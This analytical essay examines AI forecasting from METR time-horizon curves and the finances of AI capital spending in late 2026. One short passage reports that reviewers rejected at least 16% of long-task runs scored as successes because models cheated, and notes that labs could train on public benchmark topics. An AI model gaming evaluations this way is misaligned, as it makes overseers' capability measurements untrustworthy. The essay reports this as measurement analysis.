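### Few owners, but how many approaches?

CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that weak competition could turn American AI into a "digital monoculture". Fewer owners don't have to mean fewer approaches, though. Suppose ten labs have research budgets of 10 each and spend 90% of the money on scaled language models. A bust leaves two labs with 25 each:

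| | Before the bust | Survivors branch out | Survivors play safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Total research budget | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Share spent on other approaches | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Amount spent on other approaches | 10 | 15 | 2.5 |

If the two surviving labs branch out, neglected approaches get 50% more money than before, even though the industry has lost eight of its ten labs. Because total funding has halved, neglected approaches gain only if the survivors give them more than 20% of what remains.

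Researchers with unusual ideas would still have fewer places to go. If each lab independently has a 20% chance of backing a particular idea, the chance that at least one backs it is 89% with ten labs and 36% with two. In practice labs copy one another, so the loss would be smaller, and if all ten always made the same decision, closing eight would not change the idea's chance of being backed.

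## Whether fitted curves can show when progress will slow

Investors and labs would probably behave differently in a bust if they thought AI progress itself was slowing. Several researchers have therefore tried to forecast a capability slowdown by fitting a curve to METR's time horizons and extending it. The forecast depends largely on the choice of curve, because an S-curve has a ceiling and an exponential does not. METR's chart is widely followed, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

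### How late the bend shows

Early on, the logistic curve h(t) is close to the exponential K exp(r(t - t0)). Dividing that exponential by the S-curve gives:

1 + exp(r(t - t0)) = 1 / (1 - h/K)

The gap between the two therefore depends only on how much of the ceiling K the S-curve has reached. The last row of this table is for a curve that initially doubles every 131 days, which is one of METR's estimates of the doubling time for the leading models since 2023.

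| Share of the ceiling reached | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential divided by S-curve | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Months before (-) or after (+) the midpoint | -14 | -7 | 0 | +7 | +14 |

METR can't measure a single model precisely enough to detect the smaller gaps. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, roughly a factor of two either way. Errors of that size make the bend undetectable until about the midpoint. Using several models helps, but the analyst has to estimate the exponential from the same points, so a slightly slower exponential will fit part of the bend.

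In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, METR says one reason not to fit a logistic curve is that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. METR adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

### The arithmetic of a stack

How fast a stack of S-curves grows depends on how the methods combine. Suppose they multiply one another, so that the total is a product of k logistic curves with the same r. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, and each curve grows at r(1 - h/K), so the growth rate of the total is:

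r × [(1 - h1/K1) + (1 - h2/K2) + ... + (1 - hk/Kk)]

Each curve adds nearly r to this sum while it is far below its ceiling and almost nothing once it has flattened. The growth rate is therefore about r times the number of curves that haven't yet flattened.

Take four curves with evenly spaced midpoints, far enough apart that each is 98% of the way to its ceiling when the next reaches its midpoint. If the total doubles every seven months at first, it slows like this:

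| Moment | Growth rate, in multiples of r | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the first midpoint | 4.0 | 7 |
| Halfway from the first midpoint to the second | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| Halfway from the second to the third | 2.0 | 14 |
| Halfway from the third to the fourth | 1.0 | 28 |
| At the fourth midpoint | 0.52 | 54 |

So growth in a fixed stack of curves slows a little each time a curve flattens, rather than continuing exponentially and then suddenly stopping. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* includes a proof of this for any number of evenly spaced curves, with upper and lower bounds on the total at each stage.

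A logistic curve grows fastest, proportionally, at the very beginning, so in this product a method that nobody has invented yet already contributes its full r. It is more realistic to let each method multiply the total by 1 + g × h/K, where g sets the method's eventual size. This factor stays close to 1 until the method matters, then levels off at 1 + g.

With factors like these, steady exponential growth requires new curves to start as fast as old ones level off. If each method eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten, and a new one arrives every two years, the average doubling time is 7.2 months. If the next method takes four years to arrive, the doubling time over those years is more than 14 months. If a new method still arrives every two years but multiplies the time horizon by only five, the average doubling time is 10.3 months.

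Much depends on the assumption that the gains from different methods multiply. If they only added, a new method would have to contribute nine times as much as all the earlier ones combined to raise the total tenfold. Reasoning training starts from a pre-trained model and works better when that model is better, so multiplying seems closer to the truth there, but nobody has shown that it holds in general.

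### A forecast of a plateau

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania used a two-part stack of this kind in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026. They took METR's data on 15 models that had each led the field, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the same as fitting an exponential. The line explained 98% of the variation, which METR took as strong evidence of exponential growth.

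Ge and his colleagues first fitted a single S-curve to the same time horizons. Its midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They don't state a ceiling, but the midpoint falls between the releases of o3, which METR then put at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109. That puts the midpoint at about 100 minutes and the ceiling, which is twice as high, at about 200.

Their second fit separates the underlying language model from reasoning:

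time horizon = c × B(date) × (1 + g × R(date))

B is an S-curve for the base model, and R is an S-curve for reasoning that counts only for models that reason before answering. B reaches its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and R on 6 June 2026. The proposed explanation is that pre-training gains flattened as scaling became too expensive, and reasoning models then kept the total rising for a time. On this account, METR's exponential will continue only if breakthroughs keep coming.

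Ge and colleagues also tried the two-part formula with exponentials and with splines, flexible curves made of joined pieces. They compared all the fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the curve and METR's estimates. The errors make sense only in squared minutes, because no time horizon in the data reaches three hours. The last column gives the square root of each error, which is the size of a typical miss in minutes.

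| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two-part, S-curves | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two-part, splines | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two-part, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single S-curve has by far the smallest error in a comparison that favours it. It is the only curve in the table that Ge and his colleagues fitted to make squared error in minutes small. That measure depends almost entirely on the latest models. A 20% miss on GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, adds about 1 to the sum of squares, while a 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds about 1,200. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, where a 20% miss counts the same for every model.

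If g is close to zero, the two-part exponential is an ordinary exponential, so it should be able to fit the data about as well as METR's, but its error is more than eight times as large. For the same reason, the two-part S-curves should be able to match the single S-curve, but their error is seven times as large. These differences come mainly from how each curve was fitted, so they are poor evidence about which shape is right.

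All of the errors are also in-sample: each curve is tested on the same models used to fit it. The two-part formula has six adjustable numbers and METR's exponential has two, and there are 15 points to fit. Adding adjustable numbers nearly always brings a curve closer to the points used to fit it, but that is little evidence that it will predict the next one.

The model also assumes a plateau. Two S-curves multiplied together have to level off, whatever numbers go into them, so the fit can only estimate when. Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the data alone can't rule out either view, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that people who know the field should judge whether another breakthrough will come. They aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. The abstract of the version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, repeats that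 aim, though the paper has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### How the forecasts turned out

There was already some evidence against the single S-curve before the preprint appeared. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. That is well above a ceiling of 200 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the result didn't rule out that ceiling.

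METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, did exclude the ceiling. It was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By then METR had moved to a new set of tasks, which raised the estimates for some recent models, by as much as 55% for GPT-5. But even a ceiling 55% higher, at about 310 minutes (5.2 hours), falls just below the interval for Opus 4.6. Scott Alexander made fun of this miss in Astral Codex Ten.

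The two-part forecast is harder to dismiss because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then levels off. METR added the last model to its old chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart therefore had no new points for the first few months when data could have tested the forecast.

On 20 November, METR published an update that includes much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

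That is too high for the two-part forecast. Once reasoning reaches its midpoint, the factor 1 + g × R can at most double, and the base curve was already long past its midpoint. METR's old trend implied a time horizon of about six hours in June 2026, so the ceiling would be roughly 12 hours, not 40. The forecast could still be right only if the new long tasks are much easier for AI than the time people need to do them suggests.

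But the old exponential was too low as well. In January 2026, when the best model could manage tasks of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the task length models would reach by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

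METR's doubling times had already hinted at this:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

(The new-task figure for 2019 onwards uses old estimates for the earliest models.) On a single S-curve the doubling time can only get longer, but in the table it gets shorter. A stack of S-curves can speed up for a while if a new curve is steep enough, so the table is evidence against a single S-curve for the whole period, but not against a stack.

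The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says the trend is "somewhat sensitive" to which tasks it includes.

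### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids the worst problem with the Pennsylvania forecasts by testing curves on models that weren't used to fit them. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to the models released up to some date and predicted the results of the models released in the following six months. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. It did this for four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon; Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks; a mathematics index; and WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

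On the first three measures, progress has sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across all three. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, some of which imply very different progress over the next few years, so Epoch doesn't give a precise growth rate.

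WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because labs haven't trained their models to work under such tight constraints. There may also be too little data to detect a change, since WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because it needs a reliable reward. Epoch therefore doubts that progress on other tasks has sped up as much.

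Epoch was looking for acceleration, and none of the eight curves it fitted has an upper limit. One of them can bend downwards at a single date, so a sharp slowdown before April 2026 would probably have shown up. But Epoch didn't test Ge and colleagues' view that the line for reasoning models is the steep part of an S-curve. Both studies attribute the recent gains to reasoning models, but neither has data that could show how long those gains will last.

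### Problems with the time horizon itself

A fitted curve depends on the measurements behind it, and by late 2026 METR's chart had many critics. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, says that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most that year. It adds that the topics of the tasks are public, so a lab could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. The same 14 tasks strongly influenced where the single S-curve bent, because its midpoint, at about 100 minutes, fell within that range.

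The most thorough statistical critique, from October 2026, supports the trend more than its title suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. The leading models passed through that range between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 could come from tasks getting longer without getting much harder.

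Later models weren't on that stretch, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, a doubling time of just under three and a half months. Even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be about five months, still shorter than the long-run 196 days.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from the tasks it solved, without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. After rescaling to METR's units, their estimates were almost identical to METR's, with an R² of 0.996. The steady rise therefore isn't a product of that assumption.

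However, this result makes the exponential growth less impressive, because the same progress is a straight line on the ability scale. It becomes exponential only when someone converts ability into minutes of human work, and nobody knows how that conversion works for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data. If a 200-hour task turned out to be barely harder for AI than a 50-hour one, time horizons would rise sharply while models improved at their usual pace. If difficulty instead rose faster with task length than expected, the chart would bend into an S-curve even though ability was improving as fast as before.

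Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every time horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data from METR.

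Cheating may also cause more scoring errors as tasks get longer, leaving reviewers more to catch. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR checks suspicious runs and corrects the scores, so these errors need not distort the published estimates.

In the same report, the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about an hour and a half at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons rise at similar rates, so the choice of success rate shifts the dates in a forecast but makes little difference to whether the curve bends.

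Ramez Naam, a writer on technology trends, makes a more serious charge. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. (Naam derived them from scores on Epoch's index, so they aren't METR's own measurements.)

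A constant gap of 33 times would be about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would follow the same path as the benchmark about a year and a half later. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the exponential on METR's chart is a poor guide to what customers will pay for. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate.

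METR's November update provides similar evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models are therefore improving at work that needs judgement, but there is no curve to fit, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

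### How long a slowdown could stay hidden

Fitted curves are much better at detecting a slowdown that has already happened than at predicting one. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every T months, and its growth rate then falls by a fraction s. After T/s months, the old trend will be twice as high as the actual time horizon, which is roughly when the difference would stand out from the error in METR's estimates.

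| What happens | Months to a twofold gap, at a doubling time of 3.6 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops completely | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| The growth rate halves | 7.2 | 13 |
| One of four equal curves flattens | 14 | 26 |

These figures assume that labs keep releasing models and that METR has tasks long enough to test them, which wasn't the case between May and November 2026. A pause in releases would look like a plateau for a while. If progress is speeding up, the old trend is also the wrong baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A return to the earlier pace would then be a large slowdown, even though that pace was normal in 2024.

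Predicting a slowdown before it happens requires information that isn't in the curve, such as how much more compute the labs can afford or whether they have another method ready. Every point on METR's chart is consistent both with progress from scaled language models flattening soon and with a new S-curve replacing them.

Share prices can also fall before the data could show a slowdown. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value in the 45 days to 20 November 2026. If AI progress had stopped on the first of those days, the time horizon projected from the old trend would have been only about a third longer than the actual one by the last day, well within METR's margin of error.

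## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

AI revenue is growing at rates that large businesses almost never reach, but the companies earning it have promised to spend many times what they take in. That gap can make investors lose faith in them even without any sign that AI progress has slowed.

### The accounts in early December 2026

Amazon expects capital expenditure of $220 billion this year, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If Fitzgerald's total of $720–740 billion for the four biggest spenders is right, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft account for the other $500–520 billion. The table compares two of the four with the two leading independent labs.

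| $ billion | Revenue, third quarter | Operating result, third quarter | Cash flow after capital expenditure | Spending commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 40.6 | -9.1 (third quarter) | 1,080 |
| Amazon | 201.9 | 28.1 | -42.4 (year to September) | – |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | -0.6 | +3.5 (first half of 2026) | 895 |
| OpenAI | 10 | -13.5 | -45 (2026, forecast) | 750 |

Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that Amazon had its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter that its free cash flow over twelve months fell to -$42.4 billion, from +$14.8 billion a year earlier. Both figures can be right because a company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it. Each year it deducts a share of that cost, called depreciation, from its profit, instead of deducting the full price when it buys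 the chip.

Suppose a company spends 100, then 150, then 225 in successive years on equipment that it writes off over five years. In the third year it deducts a fifth of each purchase from its profits, or 95 in all, though it paid out 225. Reported profits therefore overstate the cash the company is generating most when its spending is growing fastest, and the deductions continue for years after the spending stops.

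The hyperscalers cover the gap by raising money. Rijo reports that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter. That is more than four times its cash shortfall, but Alphabet will need the extra money soon. It has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year, so if its businesses bring in about $42 billion again, the shortfall will be $21–31 billion. Baker (2026) argues in *The Big Problem With AI* that even Microsoft's large profits from other businesses can't cover its data centre plans.

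Growth in cloud profits is probably the best evidence that AI revenue can repay the spending. Google Cloud's quarterly operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, it rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Together they earned $13.9 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or about $56 billion more a year at that rate. These profits are after depreciation, but much of the equipment bought in 2026 has barely begun to show up as a cost.

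Amazon (2026) announced that AWS sales had grown 39.3%, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and AWS has a backlog of $578 billion in signed orders, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Two years of 40% growth would take AWS's annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. But the backlog will become revenue only if customers can pay, and they include AI labs that have promised to spend more than they can yet afford.

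### What the labs earn and what they owe

Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the same quarter of 2026, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. In its stock market filing, Anthropic attributes this change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

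Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before. Without price cuts and discounts, revenue would have risen by about $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so price competition has reduced revenue only slightly so far.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Selling the current model can fairly be called hugely profitable, but sceptics can reply that the research isn't optional, because a lab that stopped would end up selling an outdated model against free ones that trail the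 leaders by only a few months.

Anthropic's commitments are harder to defend. It has promised to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly the next two decades, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a slightly earlier count of $630 billion in spending contracts, of which 70%, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Anthropic's customers had contracted to pay it only about $10.8 billion as of June, according to Kahn, and many can cut their usage or leave at short notice.

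Anthropic has some room for error. It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so it hasn't had to depend on new ones. But customers who increased their spending that quickly could also cut it quickly.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. The Information first reported this in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) adds that a company presentation in July projected a total outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would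 last about three years at the 2027 rate but is less than half of the projected $278 billion.

OpenAI's sales have also stalled. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged since September and nearly 20% below the company's expectations for the quarter. Two months is a short time, and OpenAI has only just begun to earn money from advertising to ChatGPT's free users. But it has committed to an estimated $750 billion of compute by 2030, so it needs revenue to start growing again soon.

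Ed Zitron, a journalist and fierce critic of the industry, used audited accounts to show that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025 (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a smaller loss because it counts only the gap between $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of spending. The smaller figure is the better guide to the business. On that measure, OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned in 2025 and about $2.35 in the third quarter of 2026, a small improvement for a company whose revenue had roughly tripled.

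### How long a chip keeps earning

Whether revenue can repay the spending depends heavily on how long the chips last, both physically and economically. A graphics processor may run for many years before it breaks, but it stops being worth running earlier, when the rent it earns no longer covers its power, cooling and upkeep.

Feeley noted that rents for Nvidia's H100 fell about 57% in roughly two years, or about a third each year. If rents keep falling at that pace and running costs are 20% of the original rent, the rent will no longer cover them after a little under four years. If running costs are only 10%, that will take about five and a half years. A shortage of compute would lengthen these periods by slowing the fall in rents, while a better or cheaper new chip would shorten them.

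The accounts instead use a fixed number of years, and in 2025 the big cloud companies mostly wrote servers off over five or six. The middle of Fitzgerald's range is $730 billion. If chips make up 60% of that, the share of a data centre's cost that Nesta gave, they come to $438 billion. Depreciation on them is $73 billion a year over six years, or $146 billion a year over three. Using three years instead of six therefore lowers annual profit by $73 billion but leaves cash unchanged, so a sceptic who thinks chips last three years will attribute a good part of today's profits to an accounting assumption.

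### A break-even calculation

We can turn this into the revenue that one year's spending requires. Let C be the amount spent on chips, L their life in years, and B the amount spent on everything else, which lasts about 20 years. Let m be the gross margin before depreciation, meaning the share of revenue left after running costs. The revenue needed each year is then:

R = (C/L + B/20) / m

The table below shows the results with C at $438 billion and B at $292 billion. The last column adds a 10% annual return, since investors want more than their money back.

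| Chip life | Cost to recover each year ($ billion) | Revenue needed at a 50% margin | Revenue needed at a 25% margin | At a 50% margin, with a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 161 | 321 | 642 | 421 |
| 5 years | 102 | 204 | 409 | 300 |
| 6 years | 88 | 175 | 350 | 270 |

So the answer ranges from $175 billion to $642 billion a year, depending on two numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. It also depends on the chips' share of the cost. Tully says chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, and at 80% the five-year figure at a 50% margin rises from $204 billion to $248 billion.

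This pays for 2026 alone. Three years of spending at the same level would need three times as much, or $613 billion a year at a 50% margin and a five-year life. JP Morgan reached a similar figure using a different method. It estimated, according to New Left Review, that AI providers would need about $650 billion of revenue every year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the expected investment. That is about $35 a month from every iPhone user, or 0.55% of the world's GDP.

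Some of this revenue will never be reported as AI revenue. Google uses its chips to improve search and advertising, and search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter. Alphabet says AI has made the number of searches grow faster, but an outsider can't tell how much of the extra income would have come anyway. AI revenue is therefore higher than sceptics estimate when they count only the labs' sales, but lower than a hyperscaler claims if it credits AI with all of its growth.

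The hedge fund manager Harris Kupperman did a simpler version of this calculation in 2025. He first estimated that the industry needed $160 billion in annual revenue to break even, then raised that to $320 billion. At a 25% margin, $400 billion of spending requires $160 billion a year if the assets last ten years and $320 billion if they last five.

Revenue has since been higher than many sceptics expected. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate, compared with roughly $19 billion in 2025 (assuming Anthropic's third quarter that year was typical). The annual rate is two-thirds of Kupperman's first target and one-third of his second. AWS and Google Cloud also sold about $29 billion more in the quarter than a year earlier, but we can't add all of that to the labs' revenue because some of it is what the labs paid to rent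 computing.

But Kupperman's targets covered only one year's building, and the companies have kept building. Applying the same method to $730 billion of spending, with a five-year asset life and a 25% margin, gives a target of another $584 billion in annual revenue. In 2026 the labs' annual revenue grew by about $90 billion, while the revenue needed to justify the spending grew by several times as much. In *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026), Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, likewise argues that revenue can't keep paying for both the infrastructure and shareholders' returns.

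### How trouble would spread

A shortfall at one lab would matter more because the companies are also one another's investors, lenders and customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit. If investors value the company at 25 times its profits, the deal adds $175 billion to its market value. Yet no outside customer has paid anything, and the chip maker has $3 billion less cash than before.

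The deal can still turn out well if the lab uses the chips to win paying customers, because the chip maker's stake in the lab then becomes valuable. If the lab doesn't win them, the chip maker loses its investment and a customer at the same time, and its market value falls by much more than $10 billion.

Stakes in labs also make the hyperscalers' profits less steady. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and rents data centres to it. In the third quarter of 2025 Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on that investment, and its net income fell a year later mainly because the gain did not recur. Alphabet went from a $10.7 billion gain on its shareholdings to an $8.7 billion loss. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners".

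Some of the debt is also hard to see. A hyperscaler can have a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrow money and build a data centre. The hyperscaler signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the loan. The loan appears in the vehicle's accounts, but if the site loses its value, the hyperscaler still has to pay the rent or honour any guarantee.

In November the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments come to more than $4 trillion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). At this year's rate, the four biggest spenders would take over five years to spend that much on capital investment. The total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt already issued, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)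 explains, so it measures what the companies might have to pay rather than what they have borrowed. Their new bonds this year should exceed $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by financially sound companies worldwide.

The Bank of England worries about what happens when investors lower their forecasts of AI revenue. Spending commitments stay the same while the income expected to cover them shrinks. Lenders then charge more, and funds that borrowed to buy AI shares have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their loans. In the autumn this happened only on a small scale. Hedge funds reduced their borrowing, which made the price falls worse, but the Bank's staff found that the damage to other markets was limited and that Britain's financial system had held up.

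Telecoms companies also financed their boom with debt, and many of their lenders lost money. The hyperscalers are better placed because they have other profits and can stop building. Baker had thought cancelling data centres might even be good for them. Oracle and the neoclouds don't have that option.

### From October to December

Nvidia's shares began to fall after 6 October, and companies that borrow heavily were soon in trouble too. CoreWeave lost more than a quarter of its value in the middle of the month and another 11.7% the week after. By 26 October, according to Baker, its long-term debt was yielding more than 16% and Oracle's nearly 9%, a level at which investors think there is a real risk of default. In *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*, Ma (2026) quotes an economist who thought the problem lay with customers: "the AI payoff for firms has been slow to materialize".

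Alphabet's shares dropped sharply on 29 October, the day after it reported that it had burned through more cash. Amazon's fell 7% in late trading on 29 October after it reported its results, despite strong growth at AWS, its cloud business.

In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, companies in the Nasdaq composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Meta fell 12.6%, Google 10.3%, SpaceX 8.4%, Microsoft 7.5% and Amazon 7.4%. Baker calculates that by then Nvidia was down 32.7% for the year and had lost more than $2.5 trillion since its October peak.

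Prices then recovered part of the loss, leaving chip shares well up for the year. At the start of December, OpenAI was still struggling to close a funding round it had cut from $30 billion to $20 billion.

### Three causes that are easy to confuse

Investors had at least three reasons to sell, and each should have hurt different companies.

Higher interest rates hurt borrowers. A company that borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years pays $237 million a year at 6% and $305 million at 16%, so it needs 29% more income from the same chips. Consistent with this, Oracle and CoreWeave, which both depend on debt, had lost nearly half their value for the year by late November. But rates can't fully explain these losses, since they affect the whole stock market and the S&P 500 barely fell. The Bank of England attributes much of the rise in rates to the conflict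 in the Middle East, which pushed up energy prices and therefore inflation, but it thinks the AI industry's demand for capital may also be pushing rates up.

A good deal of the fall in Nvidia's shares was probably specific to the company. They were down by a third for the year in late November, while chip shares as a group were up by a third in early December. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, and Baker writes that the company had sold tens of billions of dollars of chips to Chinese front companies and that America's financial regulator is looking into financing deals Huang arranged. Lost sales to China would hurt Nvidia without reducing anyone else's demand for AI. The financing deals matter more for the industry, because some labs and neoclouds will buy fewer chips if Nvidia's new management stops funding its customers.

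Doubts about AI's returns should lower the share prices of companies that spend heavily, even those with little debt and no scandal. Alphabet is the clearest case, because its shares fell the day after it disclosed record spending and negative cash flow. But analysts had also hoped for faster growth from Alphabet, and Amazon's shares fell after a weak forecast for its retail business. The doubts were real, but the size of November's share price falls isn't a good measure of them.

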